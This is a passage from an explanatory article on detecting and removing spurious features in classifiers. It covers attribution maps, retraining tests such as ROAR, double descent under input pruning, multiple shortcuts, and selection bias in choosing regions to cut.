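| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 |

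The maps highlighted the tag whether or not a network relied on it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the ideal artifact map slightly better for a normal network (0.76) than for one that relied on the tag (0.71). Guided backpropagation was the best at finding the tag but also gave the most false alarms.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Most are low, so the two kinds of network gave different maps even on images without the tag. However, Woerl and colleagues' results suggest that two normal networks would give different maps too, so a difference alone is not a warning sign. The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag, with known-artifact scores between 0.13 and 0.35. Another table in the same paper gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, so the blur figures are less certain than those for the tag.

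### Would a person notice?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Some classifiers were normal and others relied on an artifact. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that there might be an artifact. Besides SmoothGrad, the researchers tested TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses, and influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives median ratings.

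| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no method led people to reject the faulty models. SmoothGrad had some effect, since its users rated faulty models 3, the middle of the scale, and normal models 4, while the control group rated both 4. Adding a warning didn't lower the SmoothGrad users' rating of faulty models further. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV gave the faulty models a median rating below 3.

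Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps can contain the evidence even if people don't see it. For each of three artifacts, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 normal ones, using two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained a second classifier to tell from an integrated-gradients map which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on networks and images it hadn't seen, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

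| Artifact | Flat shapes (dSprites) | Shapes in a 3D room (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Square in the top left corner | 80% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe near the left edge | 83% | 100% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 99% |

The 3D-shape classifier was at least 98% accurate even on images that lacked the artifact and came from classes unrelated to it. A person looking at the attribution maps would see no obvious sign of a fault.

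Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in how the earlier study compared maps. On one of their test sets, a map of pure noise scored 0.965 for known-artifact detection, while a perfect map scored 1. The absolute similarity scores may therefore mean little, but comparing networks that rely on the artifact with normal networks on the same images is still informative.

Their result doesn't solve the practical problem. The second classifier learned from 70 networks that relied on the artifact and 70 that didn't, and anyone able to produce those networks would already know what the artifact was.

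### Bright marks attract attribution

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) suggests that false alarms are also common with other attribution methods. In its experiments, networks learned to tell cats from dogs using 9,600 photographs, some of which had a translucent watermark in the upper part. In one version of the training data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, which made it a spurious feature. In another, half of each had it, and in a third, none did.

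The networks trained on the spurious watermark used it. Their AUC was 0.92 on held-out photographs with the same link between watermark and class as in training, but 0.79 on those where the watermark was equally common in both classes. One would therefore expect attribution to the watermark to be much higher for these networks than for the others.

Networks trained with an informative watermark gave the watermarked area only slightly more attribution than networks trained with a balanced one. In all three groups, the area received about twice the average attribution per pixel when the test image contained the watermark, and about the average when it didn't. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, depending on the method. Whether the watermark was informative or balanced in the training data explained 2% to 3%. The networks trained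 without a watermark had the highest scores.

Brightness seems to be a large part of the reason. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, the pictures looked the same and the networks performed equally well. But for two of the five methods, the watermark now lowered the area's attribution in all three groups. Methods that multiply a gradient by the input's value give larger values more weight by design. The five methods included integrated gradients and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, but not the plain gradient, so the study doesn't show how strongly brightness affects sensitivity itself.

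Clark and colleagues conclude that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, including the copyright tag in the horse pictures. A heatmap that highlights the tag is weak evidence. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the heatmap, because the predictions changed when they removed the tag from one picture and pasted it into another.

### Checking reliance directly

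After attribution identifies a region, one can change that region and see how the trained model's predictions change. A simple method is to swap the whole region between randomly chosen held-out examples, which keeps its values realistic. Doing this in two ways gives more information. Swapping between any two examples breaks the region's links with the label and with noise elsewhere in the input, while swapping only between examples of the same class preserves the link with the label.

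The table applies this to the invented laboratory and the suppressor example. All figures are for same-source tests.

| Case | Untouched | Swapped between any examples | Swapped within each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two machines, last five points | 90% | 58% | 90% |
| Suppressor, x₂ | 100% | 76% | 76% |
| 40 traces, sixty empty points | 59% | 59% | 59% |

A shortcut still works after swapping within a class, because another ill person's trace has the same offset, but a suppressor stops working because it needs the noise from its own example. Swapping the empty points changes many individual predictions but not accuracy, since it replaces one set of random contributions with another. Swapping inputs that are always zero changes nothing. Like any same-source test, this one can't distinguish a spurious feature from real signal in the region.

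The reverse test is to paste the artifact into clean inputs and count how many predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did. In the two-machine collection, adding 1 unit to the last five points of healthy people's traces turns 72% of the correct "healthy" predictions into "ill". That is below the 85% that Adebayo and colleagues required, but the same classifier loses 32 percentage points at a clinic without the offset. They chose their cut-offs to select clear cases for an experiment, so a score between 10% and 85% does not rule out reliance on the artifact.

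Pasting an artifact into images needs a control, because any unfamiliar mark can disturb a network. Clark and colleagues trained some networks without watermarks, so those networks couldn't have learned to associate watermarks with dogs. Their AUC still fell from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.87 when half the photographs in each class had a watermark. A suitable control is a different mark of the same size and brightness in the same place. If the network relies on the artifact, the artifact should push predictions towards one class much more often than the control does.

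The pasted disturbance should also reach every part of the input that it would reach in reality. Adding noise only to the suppressor x₂ changes the output of x₁ − x₂ and makes x₂ look like a shortcut, whereas adding the same noise to both inputs leaves the output unchanged. For an EEG recording, this means adding a real blink to all the electrodes, not just the frontal ones.

Both checks are worth repeating on several copies of the network trained from different random starts. At the signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59 that Woerl and colleagues measured, averaging about 12 copies makes the shared part of a gradient map twice as large as the noise. An always-zero border may have large absolute gradients in every copy, but their signs are random, so they cancel in the average. If most copies have learned a shortcut, its gradients should keep the same sign across those copies, and pasting the artifact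 should push their predictions towards the same class.

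## When should removing inputs help or hurt, in theory?

The swapping and pasting checks can show that a trained model relies on a region, but not how a model retrained without it will perform, because retraining changes all the other weights too. Theory gives an exact answer in one simple case, least squares regression, which predicts a number instead of a category and chooses the weights that minimize squared error on the training data.

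Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the expected error for independent Gaussian inputs with a variance of 1. With n training examples and d inputs in the model, where d is at most n − 2, the expected squared error on a same-source test is

(σ² + R) · (1 + d/(n − d − 1))

Here σ² is the noise variance, the variance in the target that no input can predict, and R is the variance of the signal in the inputs left out. Breiman and Freedman had already derived this result in 1983. The second factor is the increase in error from estimating the weights. A useless input has a true weight of zero, but its estimated weight is never exactly zero, so it adds a little noise to every prediction, which is overfitting in the strict sense.

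Suppose a model has 100 inputs and we remove 50 of them. The errors below are multiples of the noise variance. The last column gives the amount of signal in the removed inputs above which removing them increases the error.

| Training examples | All 100 inputs | 50 useless inputs removed | Break-even signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.01 | 1.34 | 0.51 |
| 2,000 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.026 |

Removing k of d inputs leaves the error unchanged when R/σ² = k/(n − d − 1). With 200 examples, keeping an input reduces error only if its signal is at least 1% of the noise variance. With 2,000 examples, that threshold falls to 0.05%.

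So pruning can help a lot when data are scarce, but when data are plentiful it can help only slightly and can hurt much more. With 2,000 examples, removing the 50 inputs can lower the error by at most about 0.03. If those inputs carry signal with half the variance of the noise, removing them raises the error from 1.05 to 1.54.

The same pattern holds for the invented laboratory with one machine, although its classifier is not fitted by least squares. Removing the sixty empty points raised same-source accuracy by about 4 percentage points with 40 traces. It would raise accuracy from 69% to 71% with 400 traces, and by less than half a percentage point with 4,000.

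Real inputs are rarely independent. If they are correlated but still Gaussian, the formula still holds, except that R includes only the signal that the remaining inputs can't reconstruct. Removing one of two neighbouring wavelengths that rise and fall together therefore loses little signal. A suppressor also counts as signal, because without it the model can no longer subtract the noise.

The formula also assumes that the inputs to remove were chosen without using the training labels. Deleting the inputs with the lowest sensitivity in the fitted model violates this assumption, because the model was fitted to those labels. The gain will usually be smaller than the formula predicts, since this method keeps inputs whose weights are inflated by chance.

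### More inputs than examples

Many models have more parameters than training examples. Countless sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and statistical software often returns the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. For this solution, Belkin and colleagues derived a second formula, which applies when d is at least n + 2:

S · (1 − n/d) + (σ² + R) · (1 + n/(d − n − 1))

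S is the variance of the signal in the inputs that the model does use. Suppose there are 200 examples and 1,000 inputs. Fifty of the inputs carry all the signal, which is worth four times the noise variance, and the other 950 are useless. If someone removes only useless inputs, the error changes as follows:

| Inputs kept | Expected error (multiples of noise variance) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.45 |
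| 500 | 4.07 |
| 250 | 5.88 |
| 180 | 10.47 |
| 100 | 2.01 |
| 50 | 1.34 |

Going from 500 inputs to 180 more than doubles the error, even though every removed input was noise. The error peaks when the number of inputs is close to the number of examples, because the model can then only just fit the training labels, and needs very large weights to do it. Pruning helps again once the number of inputs is well below the peak. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) notes that Duin had found similar curves much earlier for linear classifiers on real data, so the effect isn't confined to regression.

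Belkin and colleagues cite work by Hastie and others showing that the peak disappears with the right amount of ridge regularisation. A ridge penalty adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the training error, which pulls all the weights towards zero.

### Noise inputs as a hidden penalty

Useless inputs can provide that penalty themselves. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2018), in *Optimal ridge penalty for real-world high-dimensional data can be zero or negative*, proved that adding many faint random inputs to a minimum-norm model has the same effect as a ridge penalty. The proof takes a few lines. Let X be the table of training inputs, with one row per example, and y the targets. The minimum-norm weights are

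Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Now add q columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance λ/q, and call this block N. The matrix XXᵀ becomes XXᵀ + NNᵀ. Each diagonal entry of NNᵀ is a sum of q squares that average λ/q, so it approaches λ as q grows, while the other entries approach 0. The weights on the original inputs therefore approach

Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

which is exactly the ridge solution. In effect, the model fits the noise in the training labels with a great many tiny weights on the random inputs. On a new example, the contributions of those inputs almost cancel.

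In one simulation, Kobak and colleagues used 64 examples and 50 informative inputs, for which the best ridge penalty was 31. Adding noise inputs at first increased the error, as the total number of inputs approached the number of examples. With about 200 noise inputs, the error was very close to that of the best ridge model. A sensitivity profile of such a model would show weight on the noise inputs, yet deleting them without adding a penalty would make the model overfit again.

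They saw signs of the same effect in real data on 64 rats, where they predicted ten chemical measurements from the activity of 3,116 genes. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the models needed a clear penalty to avoid overfitting. With all the genes, five of the ten measurements had their lowest cross-validation error at the smallest penalty tried, and for four others, that penalty was close to the best.

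Too many noise inputs can shrink the weights too far, so that the best additional penalty is zero or even negative, as *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) confirms. *Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025) repeated one of Kobak and colleagues' experiments and lowered the test error by scaling the minimum-norm weights back up. This did not work on another of their datasets. Removing some noise inputs should help when the weights have shrunk too far, but it's hard to know in advance whether they have.

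Anyone who prunes inputs should therefore retune the penalty. Otherwise, comparing the two models mixes the effect of losing the inputs with the effect of losing the regularisation they provided.

### Removing a feature that adds no information

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found that removing a spurious feature can raise the error even when there is no noise. In their setting, the target y and the spurious feature s are both exact linear functions of the core features z, so s adds no information. There are fewer training examples than features, and the model uses the minimum-norm weights that fit those examples.

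Their smallest example has two core features, with y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example is z = (1, 0), which has s = 1 and y = 2 and contains no information about z₂.

- Without s, the model puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂.
- With s, it puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s. This fits equally well, and the sum of squared weights is 2 instead of 4.

Because s contains z₂, the second model in effect gives z₂ a weight of α, while the correct weight is 2. If α is between 0 and 4, the model with the spurious feature is closer to the truth than the model without it, and if α is 2 it is exactly right. If α is −2, the weight is off by 4, compared with 2 for the model without the feature.

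Their main theorem generalises this. Let w be the weight that the model puts on s. Let u be the part of the true weights for y that lies in directions the training data never vary in, and v the same part of the weights for s. If Σ is the covariance of the core features in the test data, removing s raises the error exactly when

w² · vᵀΣv < 2w · uᵀΣv

The left side measures the error that s adds in the unseen directions, and the right side measures how much s makes up for what the model has not learned about them. Whether removing s helps or hurts depends on Σ, so the same removal can help one group of people and hurt another.

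Khani and Liang proved that removing a spurious feature s can raise the error even when the core features that determine s are entirely different from those that determine the target y, or when s and y are unrelated in both the training and the test data.

They then tested small neural networks on two image datasets, with 1,000 labelled training examples each. In the first, which paired handwritten digits, the task was to read the left digit, and the right digit was the same 90% of the time. In the second, which used photographs of celebrities, the task was to detect lipstick, and the spurious feature was wearing earrings. The networks received the spurious feature as a separate input alongside the picture, and removal meant taking away only that input. The table gives same-source accuracy.

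| Group | Share of test data | With spurious feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all | 100% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Digits, same | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Digits, different | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% |
| Celebrities, all | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

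Average accuracy fell slightly in both cases, but it rose a great deal in the groups where the spurious feature suggested the wrong label. If the four groups of celebrities were equally common, so that earrings no longer predicted lipstick, removing the spurious feature would raise average accuracy from 73.3% to 77.6%. In the digit experiment, the difference between the models shrank as the training set grew, because more data leave fewer directions unseen.

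Khani and Liang recovered most of the lost accuracy by using unlabelled data. They used the model with the spurious feature to label 50,000 more pictures, then added these to the training data for the model without that feature. Average accuracy returned to 92.7% for the digits and rose to 83.2% for the celebrities.

Their theory covers features that the remaining inputs determine completely. The rest of a photograph usually doesn't determine what its border contains, so the theorem is most relevant to pruning when the removed region largely repeats information in the rest of the image.

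### When the artifact predicts the label

An artifact that predicts the label belongs in R, so removing it raises the error on data from the same source as the training set, unless the dataset is very small. Removal can help only on data where the artifact's link to the label is weaker, absent or reversed.

How much weaker it must be depends on where the model will be used. In the invented two-machine laboratory, pruning the last five points loses 16 percentage points where the machines are paired with the groups as in training, and gains 16 at a clinic without the offset. Pruning therefore helps overall if more than half of future cases come from clinics without the offset. If the other clinics instead pair the machines with the groups in the opposite way, the gain there is about three times as large, and pruning helps overall once those clinics supply about a quarter of the cases.

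How strongly a clue is linked to the label in the training data also matters, because a model is less likely to rely on a weak clue. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) varied the strength of this link and tested models on held-out data with the link reversed. On altered handwritten digits, methods for reducing shortcut use didn't help substantially when the spurious attribute went with the positive class up to 85% of the time. At 95%, most methods improved the AUC by roughly 5 to 10 points, and at 98% the best improved it by 25 to 30. The pattern was less regular on chest X-rays. These methods change the training instead of removing inputs, but removing inputs has the same limit, since removing a clue that the model barely uses can't improve it much.

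### Signal outside the expected range

People usually decide which inputs to remove by marking where they expect the real signal to be, and they can be wrong. *Deep learning recognition and analysis of Volatile Organic Compounds* (Della Valle, D'Arco and colleagues, 2025) trained a convolutional network to identify nine airborne chemicals, such as acetone and benzene, from more than 1,200 infrared spectra. The network was 99.5% accurate in cross-validation, where the test data came from the same source as the training data. The study then compared the network's saliency maps with the narrow ranges of the spectrum that researchers had picked by hand for an earlier set of classifiers.

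For isopropanol, the hand-picked range ran from 980 to 1,140 inverse centimetres and contained one peak, while the saliency map highlighted four or five. The maps for ethanol and styrene also extended beyond the chosen ranges. Della Valle and colleagues concluded that selecting features by hand can throw away useful information.

That's plausible, because one compound can absorb infrared light at several frequencies. But they didn't remove the extra peaks and retrain, and the maps alone don't show that the network needs those peaks. Someone who expected the signal only between 980 and 1,140 could conclude from the same map that the network relied on artifacts. A chemist who knows the compound's absorption lines can often tell which reading is right, which isn't possible from attribution alone.

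Della Valle and colleagues had already restricted the spectra to the range 700–1,300 inverse centimetres, partly because carbon dioxide and water vapour have no specific peaks there. This cut is easier to defend because it avoids a known source of interference.

### What a cut leaves behind

An artifact can also extend beyond the region where attribution found it. Suppose the ward machine in the invented laboratory adds 1 unit to each of the last five points, as before, but also adds 0.2 units to each of the other 55 empty points. This smaller addition is as faint as the signal from the illness. A sensitivity profile would show a sharp peak over the last five points and little elsewhere.

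| Points removed | Same-source test | New source without the offsets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 55% |
| Last five | 84% | 64% |
| All sixty empty points | 74% | 74% |

Pruning the peak only partly solves the problem. Compared with the score that the illness alone supports, the retrained model still scores 10 points higher on the same-source test and 10 points lower at the new clinic. If the machine also shifted the middle of the trace, pruning could not remove the artifact without also removing the signal.

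The replayed voice recordings seem to be a real example, since cutting out the dialling tones hardly changed the classifiers' decisions. Cameras may pose a similar problem for images. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) is about how vision encoders, networks that turn pictures into numerical summaries, can pick up which camera took a picture. If a camera leaves traces across the whole frame, trimming the border won't hide which camera was used.

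The mask itself can also reveal the label. A mask that covers the same region of every input carries no information, but if it follows the object, the classifier can use the mask's size and shape. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, the malignant ones are on average one standard deviation wider, and we cover each lesion with a black rectangle as wide as the lesion. A classifier that sees only the rectangles can be right 69% of the time. The masked skin pictures probably leaked the label this way, as the test with averaged backgrounds suggested.

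Other kinds of cutting cause similar leaks, for example through the padding added to trimmed recordings. Cropping a picture around an object and enlarging the result makes the sharpness depend on the object's original size.

### When there are several shortcuts

Removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. Khani and Liang give an example with one training example, in which a core feature and two spurious features all equal 1 and the target is 2. The minimum-norm model puts a weight of 2/3 on each feature. Removing one spurious feature raises the weight on the other to 1. In their experiment on celebrity photographs, removing hair colour as an input lowered accuracy for people who wore only earrings from 37.0% to 33.3%.

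Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found larger effects in UrbanCars, a dataset they built for this purpose. Each picture shows a car in front of an urban or rural background, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time.

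They trained a ResNet-50 both normally and with group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever labelled group the network currently handles worst. In some runs, the group labels covered only one of the two shortcuts. The table shows accuracy on held-out pictures built the same way, where one or both shortcuts point to the wrong class.

| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
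|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83% | 87% | 29% |
| Group DRO, background only | 92% | 69% | 40% |
| Group DRO, object only | 64% | 95% | 41% |
| Group DRO, both | 81% | 88% | 75% |

Using Group DRO to correct only for the background lowered accuracy by 17 points on pictures where the object was misleading, and correcting only for the object lowered it by 19 points where the background was misleading. In both cases, though, accuracy rose on the hardest pictures, where both clues were wrong. Group DRO doesn't remove anything from the input, so these results illustrate the risk of pruning but don't measure it.

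Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how both things can happen at once. In his model, the real signal and each shortcut point to the correct class with some probability p, independently within each class. With unlimited data, logistic regression gives each of them a weight of log(p/(1 − p)) and predicts the class from the weighted sum. Alavi studies randomising a shortcut in the training data, which reduces its weight to zero. Removing the shortcut from the input has the same effect in this model.

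Suppose a lesion's appearance points to the correct diagnosis in 90% of pictures, a ruler in 95% and a dark border in 80%. Their votes are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. The last two columns of the table cover only pictures in which the lesion's appearance points to the correct diagnosis.

| Removed | Same-source accuracy | Ruler misleads, border agrees | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.7% | Right | Wrong |
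| Border | 95.0% | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ruler | 90.0% | Right | Right |
| Both | 90.0% | Right | Right |

Removing only the border makes matters worse. Where the ruler misleads, the lesion and border together had outweighed it, by 3.59 to 2.94, but the lesion alone does not. The ruler's contribution hasn't changed, so the model doesn't rely on it more than before, unlike in Khani and Liang's example. Removing only the ruler is enough, because the lesion always outweighs the border. More generally, Alavi proved that each further removal leaves accuracy on the worst group the same or improves it, and that this group is safe once the real signal outweighs all the remaining shortcuts together.

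Alavi tested the theory on pictures of cats and dogs with four added artifacts: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each artifact matched the label 95% of the time. An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 99.2% on the same-source test and 0% on the worst combination of misleading artifacts. Randomising all four artifacts in the training pictures raised the worst-case accuracy to 70.9%. When Alavi randomised one artifact that had indicated the correct label while another still indicated the wrong one, accuracy on those pictures fell by 33 points on average.

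According to the theory, further steps should not have affected pictures whose misleading artifacts had all been randomised, but accuracy on them fell by 8.5 points. Alavi attributes this to pictures in which the animal was hard to recognise and the remaining artifacts had led the classifier to the right answer. The losses were smaller in a separate experiment with birds, where randomising the background lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5% and raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%.

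*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that a test for one known shortcut can't show whether the model has switched to an unknown one. Redundant shortcuts are also hard to detect. When Alavi added four more artifacts to the cats and dogs, changing any single one rarely changed a prediction, because the other seven still supported it. A search that counted changed predictions found nothing in three of five runs. Measuring how much the score changed, even when the predicted class didn't, revealed all eight.

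## How should the effect of removing a region be tested?

In practice, nobody knows in advance how much real signal a region holds, or how well an artifact will predict the label elsewhere. One has to train the classifier with and without the region and compare the results. A sound comparison takes six steps:

1. Set aside the test data before doing anything else. Keep a random part of the collection for the same-source test and at least one whole site, device or period for the new-source test.
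2. Choose the region from the training data only. In cross-validation, choose it again inside every fold.
3. Train a classifier on the suspect region alone, to see whether the region predicts the label.
4. Remove the region from every input, retrain from scratch and retune the regularisation.
5. Do the same with control regions of equal size and shape.
6. Repeat the training from several random starts, and report the change on both tests with an interval.

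### Choosing the region without the test data

An attribution profile depends on the labels its classifier learned from. If the test examples helped to train that classifier, the choice of region reflects their labels, and the score after pruning is too high. This is the selection bias that gave 93.3% accuracy on random labels in Baygin and colleagues' example.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured the bias caused by selecting genes before cross-validation in studies that diagnosed cancer from gene activity. One dataset had 62 colon samples with 2,000 genes each, and the other had 72 leukaemia samples with 7,129 genes each. Earlier researchers had selected a few genes using all the samples, then cross-validated the classifier. With that method, three genes gave an error of 6.5% for the colon samples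 and 0% for the leukaemia samples. When Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the gene selection inside each fold, the errors were about 15% and 5%.

They also shuffled the colon labels 20 times, so that there was nothing to learn. They then repeatedly deleted the genes with the smallest weights in a linear classifier, which amounts to pruning by low sensitivity. With 128 genes left, the uncorrected error was close to zero. The corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%, about what guessing would give. With the real labels, the corrected error stayed roughly constant until about 64 genes remained and then rose, so deleting genes made the classifier smaller but hardly more accurate.

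Suppose we have 40 traces of 100 points, all pure noise, and label 20 ill and 20 healthy at random. Using all 40 traces, we find the ten points where the group averages differ most and prune the other ninety. We then cross-validate the simple classifier from the invented laboratory by training it on 39 traces and testing it on the one left out, for each trace in turn. Its accuracy will be about 79% on average, although no classifier can beat 50% on new traces. This false accuracy arises because each left-out trace was used to pick the ten points, so it tends to fall on the correct side at those points. Picking the points afresh from each set of 39 traces brings the accuracy back to about 50%.

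The held-out inputs for an attribution profile should come from a validation split of the training data, never from the final test set. If different folds select different regions, the cross-validated score measures the whole procedure of finding and cutting a region, and the disagreement suggests that the profile is unstable.

An engineer who knows that a filter distorts the first 400 milliseconds can choose that region without seeing any labels, so there is no selection bias to correct for. But trying many regions and reporting the best one brings the bias back. If twenty binary classifiers guess independently on the same 100 test examples, the best of them will score about 59% on average.

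### Masking a fixed model and retraining it

The test that takes the least compute is to mask the region and rerun the trained model. Like the swapping and pasting checks, it doesn't measure how a retrained model would perform. The masked inputs are also unlike any of the model's training data.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed region. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, removed the bird from 1,000 photographs in four ways and tested Inception v3 on the edited images. The model recognised 92.3% of the originals. It recognised 26.4% when they blurred the bird, 13.3% when they painted it grey, 8.9% when a generative model filled in plausible background, and 4.4% when they used random noise. Some of this variation may come from the bird's outline, which remains visible after blurring.

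Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, 2026) tested several scores for attribution maps on synthetic images where they knew which pixels mattered. Average Drop was the least reliable. This popular score measures how much a fixed model's confidence falls when only the highlighted pixels remain.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") to compare attribution methods while addressing the problem of unfamiliar inputs. For every training and test image, they ranked the pixels by attribution and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered training images and tested it on the altered test images, repeating this five times for each setting. If the attribution method had found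 the informative pixels, accuracy should fall sharply.

A network trained on whole ImageNet pictures classified 76.7% of them correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but networks retrained on pictures altered this way reached 63.5%. Most of the first drop therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than from lost information.

They also built a toy dataset that shows how the two tests can give different results for the same inputs. Only four of its 16 inputs carry information about the label, but all 16 share a source of noise. Masking the other twelve quickly lowered the accuracy of a fixed linear model. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they began masking the informative inputs. The twelve inputs are suppressors, which the original model used to subtract the shared noise. A retrained model can subtract it by comparing the four informative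 inputs with each other.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy after retraining. VarGrad is the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of an image.

| How pixels were ranked | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 72.7% | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| Edge filter that ignores the model | 72.9% | 71.6% | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 72.9% | 71.0% | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
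| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 69.4% | 41.6% | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 69.2% | 39.2% | 10.4% |

Removing the pixels with the highest plain gradients reduced the classifier's accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Averaging squared gradients over noisy copies of the image was far better at identifying pixels that mattered to accuracy.

### What later work found wrong with ROAR

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that masks that follow the object leak the label in ROAR too. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of a picture, the retrained network can predict the answer from the position of the masked area. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids this leak by choosing masks independently of the image and its class. Pruning also does this when it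 removes the same region from every input.

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) blame ROAR's poor scores for integrated gradients partly on the sign of the attributions. Removing the highest-ranked pixels first leaves strongly negative pixels in place, and a retrained network can still learn from these pixels even though they count as evidence for another class. A profile built from squared gradients, which has no negative values, avoids this problem. The paper's other objection, that a retrained model can switch to redundant inputs the original model never used, does apply to pruning. Unchanged accuracy after retraining therefore doesn't mean that the original model ignored the removed region.

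*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that blurring an attribution map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the model. This is probably because blurring causes solid patches to be removed instead of scattered pixels, and neighbouring pixels can't fill in for a solid patch. On photographs of birds, a retrained network had 76% accuracy after a random 10% of the pixels were removed, but 66% after one random rectangle of the same area was removed. With 90% removed, accuracy was 62% for random pixels and 5% for a rectangle.

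Despite these problems, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) ranks ROAR among the more defensible tests of attribution, though it takes a lot of compute. Most of the criticism concerns using ROAR to rank attribution methods. The retrained model's accuracy is the right measure for someone who intends to deploy that model.

### Training on the suspect region alone

The region-only test trains a new classifier on only the suspect region. If the region holds only noise, the classifier should do no better than guessing on held-out data.

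Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, used this test early in the pandemic, when many papers reported near-perfect detection of COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Most of those papers took all their COVID images from one collection and their other images from elsewhere. Maguolo and Nanni shrank the X-rays to 360 pixels on the shorter side and blacked out a central 300-by-300-pixel square, which hid most of the lungs. They then trained AlexNet, a network from 2012, to recognise which of four collections an image came from.

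On the same-source test, the AUC for telling any two collections apart was between 0.93 and 0.999. A classifier meant to detect COVID could therefore have scored well by recognising the collection. One collection contained only children, so not all of the clues were artifacts. The COVID collection was the hardest to identify, with 88 of its 144 images assigned correctly. When the network had to separate COVID images from a collection absent from its training data, the AUC was only 0.36 to 0.68.

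Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, ran a more careful version on 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with five conditions to detect. They covered the lungs with a rectangle, which also hid the lungs' outline, and trained five networks on different folds. On test images from the same source, the lowest AUC among the five conditions was still 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60. A radiology resident found only 2 of 35 conditions in images with the lungs hidden.

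On X-rays from an American collection, the networks trained without lungs had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on whole images. This is consistent with the networks trained without lungs relying on a shortcut that works only in the original collection. But they were trained only on masked images and tested on complete ones, so unfamiliar inputs may explain part of the drop. A test on images from a new source should apply the same mask as in training.

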